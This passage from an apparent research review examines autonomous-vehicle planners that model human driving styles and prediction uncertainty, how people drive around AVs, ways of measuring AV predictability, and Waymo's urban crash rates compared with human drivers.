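Cheng and colleagues built a planner called UAMP (uncertainty-aware motion planning) around the idea that predictions about human drivers are often wrong. UAMP uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The reward rises with efficient travel and falls with collisions, strong acceleration and jerk. At each step, the AV holds its speed, accelerates, slows down, or moves one lane left or right.

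For each nearby human driver, UAMP predicts the probability of each of those five actions, rather than assigning a driving style. A network with memory summarises how each car has moved so far, and a graph network adds information about the cars around it.

The planner then measures how uncertain each prediction is by its entropy:

H = −(sum over actions of p × ln p)

Entropy is 0 when one action has a probability of 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1.61 when all five actions are equally likely. UAMP averages the entropies of the surrounding cars into a single number, ε, using the exponential distance weights described earlier so that nearer cars count more.

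As an invented example, suppose the distance scale is 20 metres. Car A is 10 metres away, with a 90% chance of holding its speed and a 10% chance of cutting in front of the AV, so its entropy is 0.33. Car B is 40 metres away and equally likely to hold its speed or slow down, so its entropy is 0.69. Car A gets 82% of the weight and car B 18%, which gives ε = 0.82 × 0.33 + 0.18 × 0.69 = 0.39.

During training, UAMP uses ε to lower its value estimates. The value of a situation is the total reward the AV can expect from then on. An ordinary planner averages the values of the possible next situations, using the predicted probabilities. UAMP instead looks for the least favourable probabilities within a distance ε of the predicted ones:

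target = reward now + γ × (lowest expected value within ε of the prediction)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences, so ε is the most probability the planner can shift from good outcomes to bad ones. In practice, the planner approximates the lowest value by sampling combinations of the neighbours' actions.

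Suppose the next situation is worth 10 if car A holds its speed and 0 if it cuts in, and the predicted chance of a cut-in is 10%. The ordinary estimate is 0.9 × 10 = 9. UAMP can shift 0.39 of the probability to the cut-in, which raises its chance to 49% and lowers the estimate to 0.51 × 10 = 5.1. The planner therefore learns to favour actions that would still work out if the car did cut in. The two estimates are almost the same when ε is near 0, but when ε is above 1, UAMP uses the value of the worst outcome whatever the prediction.

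UAMP guards against uncertain predictions much better than against confident errors. Cheng and colleagues derive a limit on how wrong an ordinary value estimate can be, but they assume that the true probabilities lie within ε of the predicted ones, which entropy does not guarantee. If the network gives a 99% chance that a driver will stay in lane, the prediction's entropy is only 0.06, so UAMP makes almost no allowance for the driver cutting in.

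### What UAMP achieved

Cheng and colleagues tested UAMP in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on roads with two, three and four lanes. All the human drivers follow the IDM, and two of its settings vary by style. The last three columns give the share of each style in the mixes they tested.

| Style | Sigma ("imperfection") | Standstill gap | Balanced | Mostly aggressive | Mostly conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
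| Aggressive | 0.8 | 1.6 m | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Normal | 0.5 | 2.0 m | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Conservative | 0.25 | 2.6 m | 20% | 10% | 60% |

Sigma is meant to make a driver less regular, so the "aggressive" setting combines short gaps with randomness. A driver can have one trait without the other, such as a habitual tailgater who is easy to predict or a distracted driver who is erratic but not aggressive.

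The standard IDM formula also has no term for randomness, so the effect of sigma depends on how SUMO implements the model, which Cheng and colleagues do not explain. If sigma had no effect on IDM drivers, the styles would differ only in standstill gap. The following distances of the most and least aggressive drivers would then differ by only about a metre, compared with 62 metres at 20 m/s for the drivers Valiente and colleagues simulated.

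The main comparison used five other methods. MVCM is a rule-based car-following model that uses information from several vehicles ahead. The other four use reinforcement learning. In IPPO, each AV learns from its own observations. rMAPPO adds information about all the traffic during training, P-DRL adds predictions from a physical model, and in MAPPO-PIS the AVs share their intentions. The acceleration cost is the root mean square of each AV's acceleration along the road, averaged over the AVs, so a lower cost means smoother driving. Success means the AV finished without a collision.

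| Method | Cost, 2 lanes | Success | Cost, 3 lanes | Success | Cost, 4 lanes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVCM | 0.551 | 100% | 0.368 | 100% | 0.617 | 100% |
| rMAPPO | 0.299 | 85% | 0.658 | 91% | 0.855 | 100% |
| IPPO | 0.243 | 100% | 0.306 | 96% | 0.869 | 100% |
| P-DRL | 0.516 | 94% | 0.273 | 98% | 0.832 | 98% |
| MAPPO-PIS | 0.422 | 91% | 0.209 | 96% | 0.632 | 100% |
| UAMP | 0.143 | 100% | 0.203 | 100% | 0.567 | 100% |

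UAMP was the smoothest on all three roads. Its smoothness cost was 41% below the next best method's in two-lane traffic, 8% below in four lanes and only 3% below in three. The results don't include variation between training runs, so the 3% difference could easily be chance.

UAMP had no failures, which made it safer than most of the learned methods and as safe as the rule-based MVCM. (Cheng and colleagues' results contradict their statement that every method succeeded in two-lane traffic.) UAMP also drove more smoothly than MVCM. Both took 38.4 simulation steps in two lanes, and UAMP was quicker on the wider roads.

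### Changing the mix of drivers

Cheng and colleagues also varied the mix of styles in three-lane traffic, comparing UAMP with rMAPPO and MVCM.

| Traffic | Steps: UAMP | Steps: rMAPPO | Steps: MVCM | Cost: UAMP | Cost: rMAPPO | Cost: MVCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly conservative | 11.4 | 12.9 | 14.6 | 0.164 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Balanced | 14.0 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 0.454 | 0.787 | 0.885 |
| Mostly aggressive | 20.9 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 0.174 | 0.762 | 1.042 |

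In mostly aggressive traffic, UAMP's acceleration cost was 77% lower than rMAPPO's, but its trips took 15% longer. UAMP might have driven more carefully because nearby vehicles were harder to predict, but that doesn't explain why it drove less smoothly in the balanced mix than in either of the others. Cheng and colleagues report no success rates for these mixes, so we can't tell from this test whether UAMP was safer among aggressive drivers.

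An older experiment suggests that conservative drivers can be the greater obstacle. In *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Hang and colleagues (2023) simulated a junction without traffic lights where 60% of the vehicles were AVs. They based the human drivers on 79 close interactions at a junction in Shanghai, which they sorted into three groups using k-means clustering. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what each group cared about. The weight on safety was 3.69 for aggressive drivers, 5.70 for normal drivers and 8.44 for conservative drivers, while the weights on efficiency hardly differed.

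When conservative drivers replaced normal ones in 20% of the traffic, the share of vehicles slower than 2.4 m/s rose from 22% to 67%. The conservative drivers had a target speed of 1.6 m/s, about walking pace, so they counted as slow by design. But they could directly account for only about 20 points of the 45-point rise, so most of it probably came from vehicles stuck behind them. Adding aggressive drivers instead also raised the share of slow vehicles, even though those drivers had a higher target speed. Total delay changed little in either case.

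Fang and colleagues then used the mix of drivers they had observed in Shanghai, which was 13% aggressive, 41% normal and 46% conservative. Replacing the normal drivers with AVs cut total delay by 42.5%. The AVs' planner chose which streams of traffic should go first and did not estimate anyone's driving style, so this result is stronger evidence for cooperation between AVs than for style models.

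*Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion* tests whether AVs trained in one mix of driving styles can cope with another. Its system, DIACC, controls AVs that communicate with each other at bottlenecks where a road loses lanes. The AVs trained in traffic with 20% aggressive, 60% normal and 20% conservative drivers. The researchers then changed the mix and moved the bottlenecks without retraining the AVs. There were 25 vehicles, 10 of them AVs. Safety-critical events include collisions, emergency braking, very small gaps and very low time to collision (TTC).

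| Lanes lost | Aggressive / normal / conservative | Speed, no AVs | Events, no AVs | Speed, DIACC | Events, DIACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 / 40 / 40 | 14.4 m/s | 6.4% | 19.1 m/s | 0% |
| 25% | 40 / 40 / 20 | 16.5 m/s | 5.6% | 20.5 m/s | 0% |
| 50% | 20 / 40 / 40 | 10.6 m/s | 8.8% | 16.6 m/s | 4.0% |
| 50% | 40 / 40 / 20 | 12.7 m/s | 9.2% | 15.9 m/s | 8.0% |

DIACC increased speed in every mix of driving styles tested, but it barely improved safety at the harder bottleneck when 40% of the drivers were aggressive. In that setting, events occurred in 8% of cases with DIACC and 3.2% with AVs that followed simple cooperative rules, although the latter were slightly slower. In a denser test at the same bottleneck, with 30 vehicles and the original mix of styles, events occurred in 20% of cases both with DIACC and without AVs.

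### Training among varied drivers

Valiente and colleagues ran the clearest test of varied training. Four communicating AVs shared a motorway with 18 human-driven vehicles, one of which had to merge or take an exit. The AVs' reward counted other vehicles' progress as well as their own. The researchers trained the same AV software among aggressive, normal or conservative drivers, or an equal mix, and tested each version in all four kinds of traffic. Their error score gave two-thirds of the weight to crashes and one-third to lost distance.

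AVs generally did best in the kind of traffic they had trained in. Those trained among conservative drivers and tested among aggressive ones did worst. Valiente and colleagues think this is because conservative drivers make room for a merging vehicle, so the AVs learn to rely on them and do not learn to open a gap themselves when other drivers won't yield. Training among normal drivers or a mix transferred best, probably because the AVs met both drivers who yielded and drivers who did not.

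This supports varied training, but training among normal drivers alone also worked well. The benefit may come from meeting some drivers who do not yield rather than from seeing all three styles. The aggressive drivers also had the physically impossible braking settings described earlier, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real traffic.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Model Diverse Driving Behaviors in Highly Interactive Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, varied selfishness instead of headway. Their system, PeMN, gives each simulated driver a "personality" α between 0 and 1. When other vehicles are within 40 metres, most of the driver's reward is

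reward = α × own reward + (1 − α) × other vehicles' reward

A driver with α = 1 cares only about its own progress, and collision rates generally rose with α. The researchers used drivers with several personalities to train an AV to pass oncoming cars on a narrow road with obstacles. They then tested it and three standard learning methods against six personalities at three levels of difficulty. The table averages their results over the six personalities and also gives each method's lowest result. At each level, it includes only the standard method with the highest average.

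| Difficulty | PeMN: average success | PeMN: lowest | Best rival: average success | Best rival: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 68% | 71% | 33% |
| 3 | 62% | 26% | 52% | 15% |
| 6 | 53% | 35% | 48% | 17% |

The AV trained with PeMN had the highest success rate in 10 of the 18 combinations, tied in two and lost in six. Against fully selfish drivers on the easiest road, it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 98% for IPPO. Its main advantage was that it rarely failed badly, whereas the other methods often did very well against one personality and very poorly against another.

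PeMN is a weaker test of varied training than the swaps by Valiente and colleagues, because the methods it was compared with also learned differently. Liu and colleagues could have isolated the effect by training the same AV twice, once among drivers with a single personality and once among drivers with many. Even the better method succeeded only 53% to 86% of the time on average, far below what a real car would need.

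### What the ablations test

An AV trained among varied drivers may not use their driving styles. Liu and colleagues deliberately withheld the other drivers' personalities from their AV. In DIACC, an AV's software has data on which neighbouring vehicles are human-driven, but no label for how each person drives. Any information about style must be implicit in what the network learned from the drivers' movements.

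UAMP has the cleanest ablation for uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues first removed the predictions, then restored them without the lowered value estimates that account for uncertainty. Predictions made the AVs faster in all three road layouts, but without the lowered estimates, fewer AVs arrived safely and the ride was rougher. The complete system kept most of the extra speed and reduced collisions. This is good evidence that a planner should not treat its predictions as facts. The ablation does not test driving-style models, because UAMP predicts actions rather than styles. It also did not include a version of UAMP with equal weights for near and far cars, so it cannot show whether weighting cars by relative distance helped.

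| Claim | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training among varied drivers helps | Valiente and colleagues: same software, different training traffic | Mixed or normal traffic transferred best |
| Knowing each driver's style helps | Sunberg and colleagues (2017): planner given drivers' true settings | Half as many hard brakes at equal speed |
| | Qiu and colleagues: style estimate added or removed | No gain in deciding, about 3 points more successful lane changes |
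| Allowing for uncertainty helps | Cheng and colleagues: lowered value estimates removed | More failures and a rougher ride without them |

Neither test shows conclusively whether knowing drivers' styles makes automated driving smoother and safer, because one planner had information that no AV will have and the other drove among cars that could not react. A better experiment would run the same planner in reactive traffic with correct style labels, with no labels, and with the correct labels shuffled among the drivers. If the shuffled labels worked as well as the correct ones, any gain over no labels would have to come from something other than knowing each driver's style.

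### Drivers unlike those in training

Changing the proportions of the three styles is a mild test, because the AV has already encountered every kind of driver. Mu and colleagues gave their platooning system a slightly harder test. They trained AVs among the three styles compared earlier, then shifted all the human drivers' car-following and lane-changing settings by up to 10% in either direction. The share of AVs in platoons, average speed and road capacity all changed by well under 5%.

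That is reassuring, but a 10% shift is small compared with the differences between the styles. It changes a normal driver's headway from 1.5 seconds to 1.35 or 1.65, well inside the 1.0 to 2.0 seconds that the AVs encountered in training. Only drivers at the ends of that range move outside it, and only slightly.

The platooning results also provide little evidence about smoothness or safety. With half the vehicles automated, 89% of the AVs drove in platoons under the learned system, compared with 79% under a cooperative rule and 70% under MOBIL, but average speeds were almost the same. The learned system had no collisions, but separate safety rules blocked any lane change with a time to collision below 2.5 seconds and stopped two AVs from entering the same gap. The MOBIL version lacked these rules and crashed in up to 2% of runs.

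Distelzweig and colleagues ran a harder test, putting several planners through the 1,000 difficult scenes described earlier while changing the software that drove the surrounding traffic. Some of that traffic followed the IDM, and some came from self-play, in which one program learns by controlling every vehicle in the scene. For the three styles, they trained a program whose reward has ten adjustable weights, then chose one set of weights for each style.

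A planner scores 0 in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and for staying aligned with the lane and near its centre. PDM is a rule-based planner that compares 15 possible speeds, and SMART is a neural network trained to imitate recorded drivers. The hybrid uses PDM and switches to the self-play planner when PDM finds no acceptable option.

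| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Aggressive | Normal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 21 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| PDM | 29 | 24 | 21 | 14 | 8 |
| SMART | 34 | 28 | 24 | 19 | 10 |
| Self-play | 59 | 45 | 46 | 43 | 40 |
| Hybrid | 74 | 57 | 53 | 47 | 39 |

The self-play planner scored 59 among drivers like itself and 40 to 46 among the other types of driver. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that planners trained this way overfit by learning to exploit the habits of the drivers they trained with. The scores only partly support this. PDM and the IDM planner, which had no training partners to overfit to, also got their best scores in self-play traffic. PDM scored 15 points lower in normal traffic than in self-play traffic, and the self-play planner scored 17 points lower. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from traffic that is harder for planners in general.

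Every planner scored lower among conservative drivers than among aggressive ones, and the same was true in 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. A planner scores 0 if it crashes, but also if it is stuck behind slow traffic and never reaches its goal, so the lower scores do not show that conservative drivers caused more crashes. Slow vehicles similarly filled the junction in Fang and colleagues' simulation. In the UAMP experiment, by contrast, trips were quickest in mostly conservative traffic.

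### How realistic is the traffic?

These disagreements are less surprising once we compare what the researchers mean by "aggressive".

| Experiment | What makes a simulated driver aggressive |
|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | More randomness and a slightly shorter standstill gap |
| Fang and colleagues | Higher speed and less weight on safety |
| Valiente and colleagues | Very short headway, extreme acceleration and braking, no politeness |
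| Liu and colleagues | More weight on its own reward than on others' |
| Mu and colleagues | Shorter headway and less politeness |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | A different set of reward weights in a learned program |

A planner that copes with one of these drivers may not cope with another. Valiente and colleagues distinguish selfishness from aggression, noting that a selfish driver may drive cautiously for self-protection. By that distinction, PeMN varies a different quality from the other experiments. Only Fang and colleagues estimated their drivers' preferences from recorded behaviour, and they had just 79 interactions at one junction.

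Simulators can also hide safety risks. The DIACC study used a SUMO safety mode that stops human-driven vehicles from colliding with each other, so that such crashes would not distort the results. This is reasonable when comparing AV software, but it also excludes crashes between human drivers that an AV causes by braking or merging awkwardly in front of them.

Replaying recorded traffic avoids invented driving styles, but the recorded drivers cannot react to the AV. Qiu and colleagues ran their test this way, and Distelzweig and colleagues did the same with their planners. SMART, which is trained on recordings, can instead control the surrounding traffic and react to the AV. It came first in a 2024 contest for realistic simulated traffic, but it reproduces typical driving and has no setting for style.

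The choice of simulated traffic can change which planner looks better. The self-play planner beat the SMART planner 45 to 28 among IDM drivers, but SMART was slightly ahead, 38 to 37, among replayed drivers.

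## How do people respond to cautious and assertive autonomous vehicles?

People seem to drive differently around AVs, but most of the measured changes are small, and their direction depends on speed, trust and what the AV does. Most simulations leave this out and have human drivers follow the same rules whatever vehicle is ahead. In *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) found only two simulation studies of mixed traffic that gave people different rules for following an AV. Both had people leave a longer gap, in one case 2.4 seconds instead of 1.8. Neither offered evidence for the longer gap, and several experiments found that people follow AVs more closely.

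### When only the traffic changes

An AV can change how people drive without changing their habits, by leaving longer or shorter gaps. Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, had 160 people drive 12 km of motorway in a driving simulator. They used the recordings to set the parameters of the human drivers in VISSIM, a traffic simulator, and then added AVs. Cautious AVs kept a headway of 3 seconds and assertive ones 1 second, and AVs made up 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the traffic. The results therefore describe simulated drivers with fixed settings, not how the 160 people reacted to AVs.

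| Simulated human drivers | As cautious AVs became more common | As assertive AVs became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | Shorter | Shorter |
| Speed relative to the vehicle ahead | Higher | Lower |
| Acceleration | Gentler | Gentler |
| Braking | Much gentler | Gentler |
| Lane changes | More | Fewer |

The AVs' style accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance in headway but about 14% of the variance in lane changes. Saljoqi and colleagues think that the long gaps around cautious AVs gave the simulated drivers room to change lanes, and that after each change they had to adjust to the speed of a new vehicle ahead. Real drivers might use those gaps more or less often, because the model leaves out trust and emotion.

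In experiments where people drove among AVs, they followed the vehicle ahead more closely in some conditions and less closely in others. In a simulator study by de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij (2023), which Reddy and colleagues summarise, the median headway was 2.09 seconds without AVs, 1.70 when half the vehicles were AVs and 1.35 when all of them were. The AVs followed closely and looked like any other car, so the participants must have been responding to how the traffic moved. In a study by Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022), drivers' average headway among unmarked AVs rose from 3 to 3.5 seconds on the main motorway but fell from 2.3 to 1.3 near on-ramps, where the right-hand lane was more congested.

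### An AV's looks and its driving

Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of recognising an AV from the effect of how it drives. At Delft University of Technology, 47 people each made four simulated drives, in which the other vehicles looked like either AVs or ordinary cars and drove like either AVs or people. Vehicles that drove like AVs kept strictly to the speed limit and held a constant headway. At the end of each drive, participants followed a car along a single lane for about six minutes. The researchers fitted the IDM to each stretch, which gave 173 usable sets of parameters.

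People left about 1.5 metres less room at a standstill when the car ahead looked like an AV. The AV's driving style had no significant effect of its own, but the experiment was a weak test of it because participants met the two styles earlier in the drive. When the researchers measured following, the cars ahead differed only in appearance, so the result shows only that remembering a style made no clear difference.

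The AV's looks had a small effect on the standstill gap compared with other influences, and did not significantly change headway. The gap was 2 to 3 metres shorter on the second and fourth drives than on the first, probably because people were getting used to the simulator. Drivers over 70 left a gap about 4 metres longer than those under 45, and kept a headway about a second longer. When an AV predicts what the driver behind it will do, who that driver is seems to matter more than whether they have noticed that they are following an AV.

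An average can also hide opposite reactions. In a field test by Zhao and colleagues (2020), people who trusted AVs followed a recognisable one more closely, while sceptics kept farther back. Neither group changed its behaviour when the AV was unmarked. The way an AV moves can still affect the drivers behind it when they don't recognise it. Mahdinia and colleagues (2021) analysed a field test in which people followed an unmarked car that reproduced either an AV's speed changes or a human driver's. The followers' speed was 19% less volatile and their acceleration 24% less volatile behind the AV pattern than behind the human one.

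### Do aggressive drivers treat AVs differently?

In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang used a questionnaire to select 12 aggressive, 12 normal and 12 conservative drivers. The pandemic prevented their planned simulator sessions, so participants watched videos online and said what they would do.

In the first set of videos, participants imagined following either a purple car, which they knew was an AV, or a blue car with a human driver. The AV drove very cautiously. For example, it waited three seconds after a light turned green and stopped at a yellow light that the human driver went through. Aggressive and normal drivers felt more anxious and less comfortable behind the AV, and were more inclined to do something forceful, such as overtaking or honking. Among aggressive drivers, the odds of this were about 5 times as high behind the AV as behind the human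 driver, and among normal drivers they were about 10 times as high. Conservative drivers showed no significant change.

The second set of videos stopped before showing what the other vehicle would do. Participants chose, for instance, whether to turn left across its path or wait. Only the aggressive drivers were more willing to take advantage of an AV than of a human driver, with odds 2.6 times as high.

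These results do not establish that the three groups react differently to AVs. A significant change in one group but not another can arise by chance, and Ma and Zhang found no significant difference between the groups in a direct test. However, groups of 12 are too small to rule out a difference. The first set of videos also cannot separate dislike of AVs from impatience with a car that sits at a green light. If the pattern is real, a normal driver may behave like an aggressive one behind a hesitant AV, and a driving-style model fitted to traffic without AVs would not predict this.

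### Following AVs on public roads

Recordings from AVs' own sensors avoid the artificial setting, but they capture only short encounters. In *Sharing the Road*, Huang, Wen and colleagues analysed 229 cases of people following a Waymo AV on American highways and 1,246 of people following each other, each lasting 15 to 20 seconds. People kept a shorter headway behind AVs than behind human drivers at speeds below 45 km/h, and a longer one above 85 km/h. They also left about 0.8 metres more space to the side when passing an AV, although this comparison rests on only 63 passes.

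Above 38 km/h, time to collision was shorter behind AVs, even at the speeds where people kept a longer headway. Huang and colleagues suggest that drivers found it harder to anticipate an AV's speed changes.

*Characterizing Heterogeneous Car-Following Behaviors of Human Drivers in Mixed Traffic* (Sun, Huang and He, 2024) used far more data, with 19,754 cases of people following AVs and 22,840 of people following other human drivers. Clustering produced the four car-following styles that *MetaFollower* attributes to Waymo data, but the recordings came from AVs operated by Lyft in Palo Alto, California. In the table, speed variation is the standard deviation of the percentage changes in speed between consecutive readings.

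| Following style | Share of cases | Speed variation behind AVs, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Close at higher speed, mild reactions | 60% | 0.02 points larger |
| Close at higher speed, strong reactions | 7% | No significant difference |
| Close at low speed | 28% | 0.20 points smaller |
| Long gap at low speed | 5% | 0.44 points smaller |

Time to collision (TTC) was shorter behind AVs in all four driving styles. In the largest group, the difference would reduce a TTC of 10 seconds to about 8. This may be a safety concern, since many recorded AV crashes involve a person driving into the back of the AV.

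Little evidence supports the claim that people's speed varies more behind AVs in fast traffic. Sun and colleagues found this in only one driving style, and the increase was a tenth the size of the reduction they found among close followers at low speed. They advise caution about the finding. Huang and colleagues report larger variation behind AVs at high speed in their abstract, but their results show smaller variation above 43 km/h.

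These four style labels, like many others, partly describe the traffic, because the clustering used the lead vehicle's average speed and how much that speed varied. Neither set of recordings can show whether people reacted to an AV because they recognised it or because of how it drove.

### Response maps

Researchers can model how a driver's acceleration depends on what the AV is doing, instead of comparing averages. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, using recordings of 50 people in a virtual-reality simulator. Each person met an AV at a four-way intersection with yield signs. The AV matched the driver's speed on the approach, so both arrived at about the same time. One type of AV always yielded and another never did. A third, called Contingent, used a neural network trained on encounters between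 human drivers to decide when to go.

The response map is a linear formula:

driver's acceleration = w₁ · (driver's recent positions) + w₂ · (AV's recent positions) + b

Acceleration runs from −1 to 1, where negative values mean braking. "Recent" means a three-second window that ended half a second earlier, to allow for reaction time. The weights w₁ and w₂ each have one value for every position in the window. The researchers chose the weights and the constant b to minimise the squared error. They fitted a separate formula for each intersection layout, type of AV and order of crossing. To draw the map, they kept the driver's path fixed, moved the AV's path to different places, and coloured each place by the predicted acceleration.

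In 19 of the 31 groups with enough data, the maps showed the expected pattern, in which the driver braked as the AV approached, waited while it crossed, and then accelerated. In other maps, the pattern depended on the type of AV. In one layout where the AV crossed first, drivers braked when the yielding or responsive AV was close, but accelerated with the AV that never yielded, because it cleared the intersection quickly. Where neither vehicle had a clear right of way, drivers facing the yielding AV started to go, then braked and waited, and finally went. With the other two types, they held back from the start.

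A model of human drivers that ignores how the AV behaves would have to make the same prediction in all these cases. However, the comparison is only visual, and there is little evidence that the formulas fit well. Broaddus and colleagues point out that every formula had a mean squared error below 1, out of a maximum of 4, but a formula that always predicted zero acceleration would also have an error of at most 1. The two largest errors were 0.59 and 0.63, and the researchers do not compare any of the errors with this baseline.

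The counts of who crossed first are easier to interpret.

| Type of AV | Encounters | Human driver crossed first |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 199 | 76% |
| Contingent (responsive) | 200 | 58% |
| Never yields | 195 | 5% |

The AV that always yielded still crossed first in about a quarter of encounters, probably because the human driver hesitated or yielded too. Yielding therefore does not ensure that the other driver goes first if they do not realise in time that the AV is giving way.

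### How to measure an AV's predictability to others

The simplest measure is forecast error. An observer, or a program standing in for one, sees the start of an AV's movement and predicts where it will be a few seconds later. If the predicted position is 60 metres ahead but the AV brakes and covers only 48, the error is 12 metres. Another measure is how far the AV's path lies from the range of paths that people take in the same situation.

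Prediction error and distance from human paths can both miss what matters to other drivers. When a car stands still at a green light, a program that extends its current motion will correctly predict that it stays put for the next second, but the driver behind will be baffled. Distance from human paths penalises an unusual manoeuvre even when the AV has signalled it clearly.

ISO 26262, an international standard for preventing harm from malfunctions in road vehicles, rates hazards partly by how well the driver could avoid harm, which does not work for a car without a driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding evidence on how well the AV can fall back to a safe state and on its predictability, defined as how far other road users can anticipate its behaviour before they must commit to a response.

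| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Conformity | Share of expected movements that are at least as unlikely as what the AV did; a low share means unusual driving |
| Intent clarity | How sure an observer would be about which manoeuvre is coming |
| Signal consistency | Time between indicating and moving, and number of conflicts between signals and motion |
| Kinematic surprise | Number of moments of high jerk without a visible reason |

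Intent clarity uses entropy, as UAMP does, but here the uncertainty is about the AV:

clarity = 1 − entropy ÷ highest possible entropy

Suppose a driver thinks an AV on the slip road will either merge in front or wait. If the driver considers both equally likely, the clarity score is 0. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.53, and at 99% and 1%, it is 0.92. The score would also be 0.92 if the driver were 99% sure of the wrong manoeuvre. Shinde and colleagues therefore also test when the observer becomes confident in the right manoeuvre. If the driver must decide within 3 seconds and needs 1.5 seconds to respond, the AV's intention has to be clear within the first 1.5 seconds.

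The worst of the four measures sets the AV's overall predictability grade, so smooth driving cannot make up for misleading signals. Researchers would have to set the thresholds from data, and the thresholds would differ between, say, cyclists and lorry drivers. The framework has no test results yet. Shinde and colleagues also warn that a measure used to train an AV cannot serve as independent evidence that the AV is predictable. The same objection would apply to TGLD, the planner rewarded for being decisive, if its designers cited that reward as proof.

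### Is human-like driving the most predictable?

People learn to anticipate other drivers by watching how humans drive, so a car that breaks the usual patterns surprises them. In Ma and Zhang's study, four of the 12 aggressive drivers said that AVs were less predictable than human drivers. One gave the example of an AV stopping at a green light, and said that the human-driven car "followed the same driving guidelines" as the participant.

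Human drivers are not always easy to predict, and neither is an AV that copies them. The Contingent AV, which imitated how people decide when to yield, produced less regular outcomes than the two AVs with simple rules. Someone who knew which type of AV they were facing could have correctly guessed who would cross first 95% of the time with the AV that never yielded, 76% with the one that always yielded, and 58% with the Contingent AV. Knowing the intersection layout as well would have raised the last figure to 66%. Some of the uncertainty came from the human drivers' own choices.

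Driving can be predictable without being good, since the AV that never yielded also took the right of way from people who had it. The comparison shows that a simple rule can be easier to anticipate than human-like judgement, provided that people know the rule. A driver who meets an AV for the first time has only human driving to go by, while someone who passes the same company's AVs every day can learn how they drive. The Delft experiment hints at this, because headways and desired speeds varied less between drives when the other vehicles both looked and drove like AVs than when they did neither.

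Shinde and colleagues do not require an autonomous vehicle to imitate the average driver. They note that recordings of human driving can include unsafe habits, so a difference between the vehicle's driving and the recordings needs explaining but is not automatically a fault.

### What passengers prefer

Passengers also judge an AV's style, and designers often assume that people want a car that drives as they do. In *Comparing Subjective Similarity of Automated Driving Styles to Objective Distance-Based Similarity*, Kamaraj, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether the measured similarity between a person's driving and the car's matches the similarity that person perceives. Twenty-four people drove through simulated intersections with stop signs, then rode through them in a car that used aggressive, normal and conservative styles. They rated how similar each style was to their own.

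The researchers measured the difference between each person's speed and the automated car's in three ways. Only the simplest measure, which compares the two speeds at the same moments, predicted the ratings. It did so only when there was no cross traffic, and only on the approach to the stop, not when pulling away. The automated style and the measured difference together explained 9% of the variation in the ratings. Adding differences between people raised this to 64%. Two passengers whose own driving is equally close to the automated style by this measure may therefore disagree about how familiar it feels.

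Many people may not want an automated car to drive the way they do. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 14 people drive on a simulated motorway and then adjust an automated car until they were comfortable with it. Whatever their own style, they chose automated driving that was slower and smoother than their own, with longer headways. The car also kept closer to the middle of the lane, but participants could not adjust lane position, so some of the calmness probably came from the software rather than their choices.

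Even if passengers do prefer a calm driving style, it may not suit the surrounding traffic as well. The longer headways passengers chose would leave gaps like those that simulated drivers in Saljoqi and colleagues' study used for extra lane changes.

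## What do autonomous vehicles on public roads show?

Waymo's driverless taxis crash much less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. This is the best safety evidence from public roads, but it is weak evidence about models of driving style. It comes from one company, leaves out motorways, and does not show how much of the difference comes from predicting other drivers and how much from never being drunk, tired or distracted.

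### How often Waymo's cars crash

The evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four urban areas. It excludes freeways (motorways) because driverless Waymos did not use them at the time.

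AV companies must report far more crashes than ordinary drivers do. Until 2025, federal rules required them to report any physical contact, however slight, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' AVs and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos. These judgements are subjective, but they roughly match actual police involvement, which occurred in 68% of the incidents coded as reportable and 16% of those coded as not reportable.

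| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

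The Austin result tells us very little because Waymo drove only 555,000 miles there. At the human rate, we would expect 1.9 crashes over that distance, and Waymo had two. One crash fewer would have made its rate 48% lower than the human rate, and one more would have made it 55% higher.

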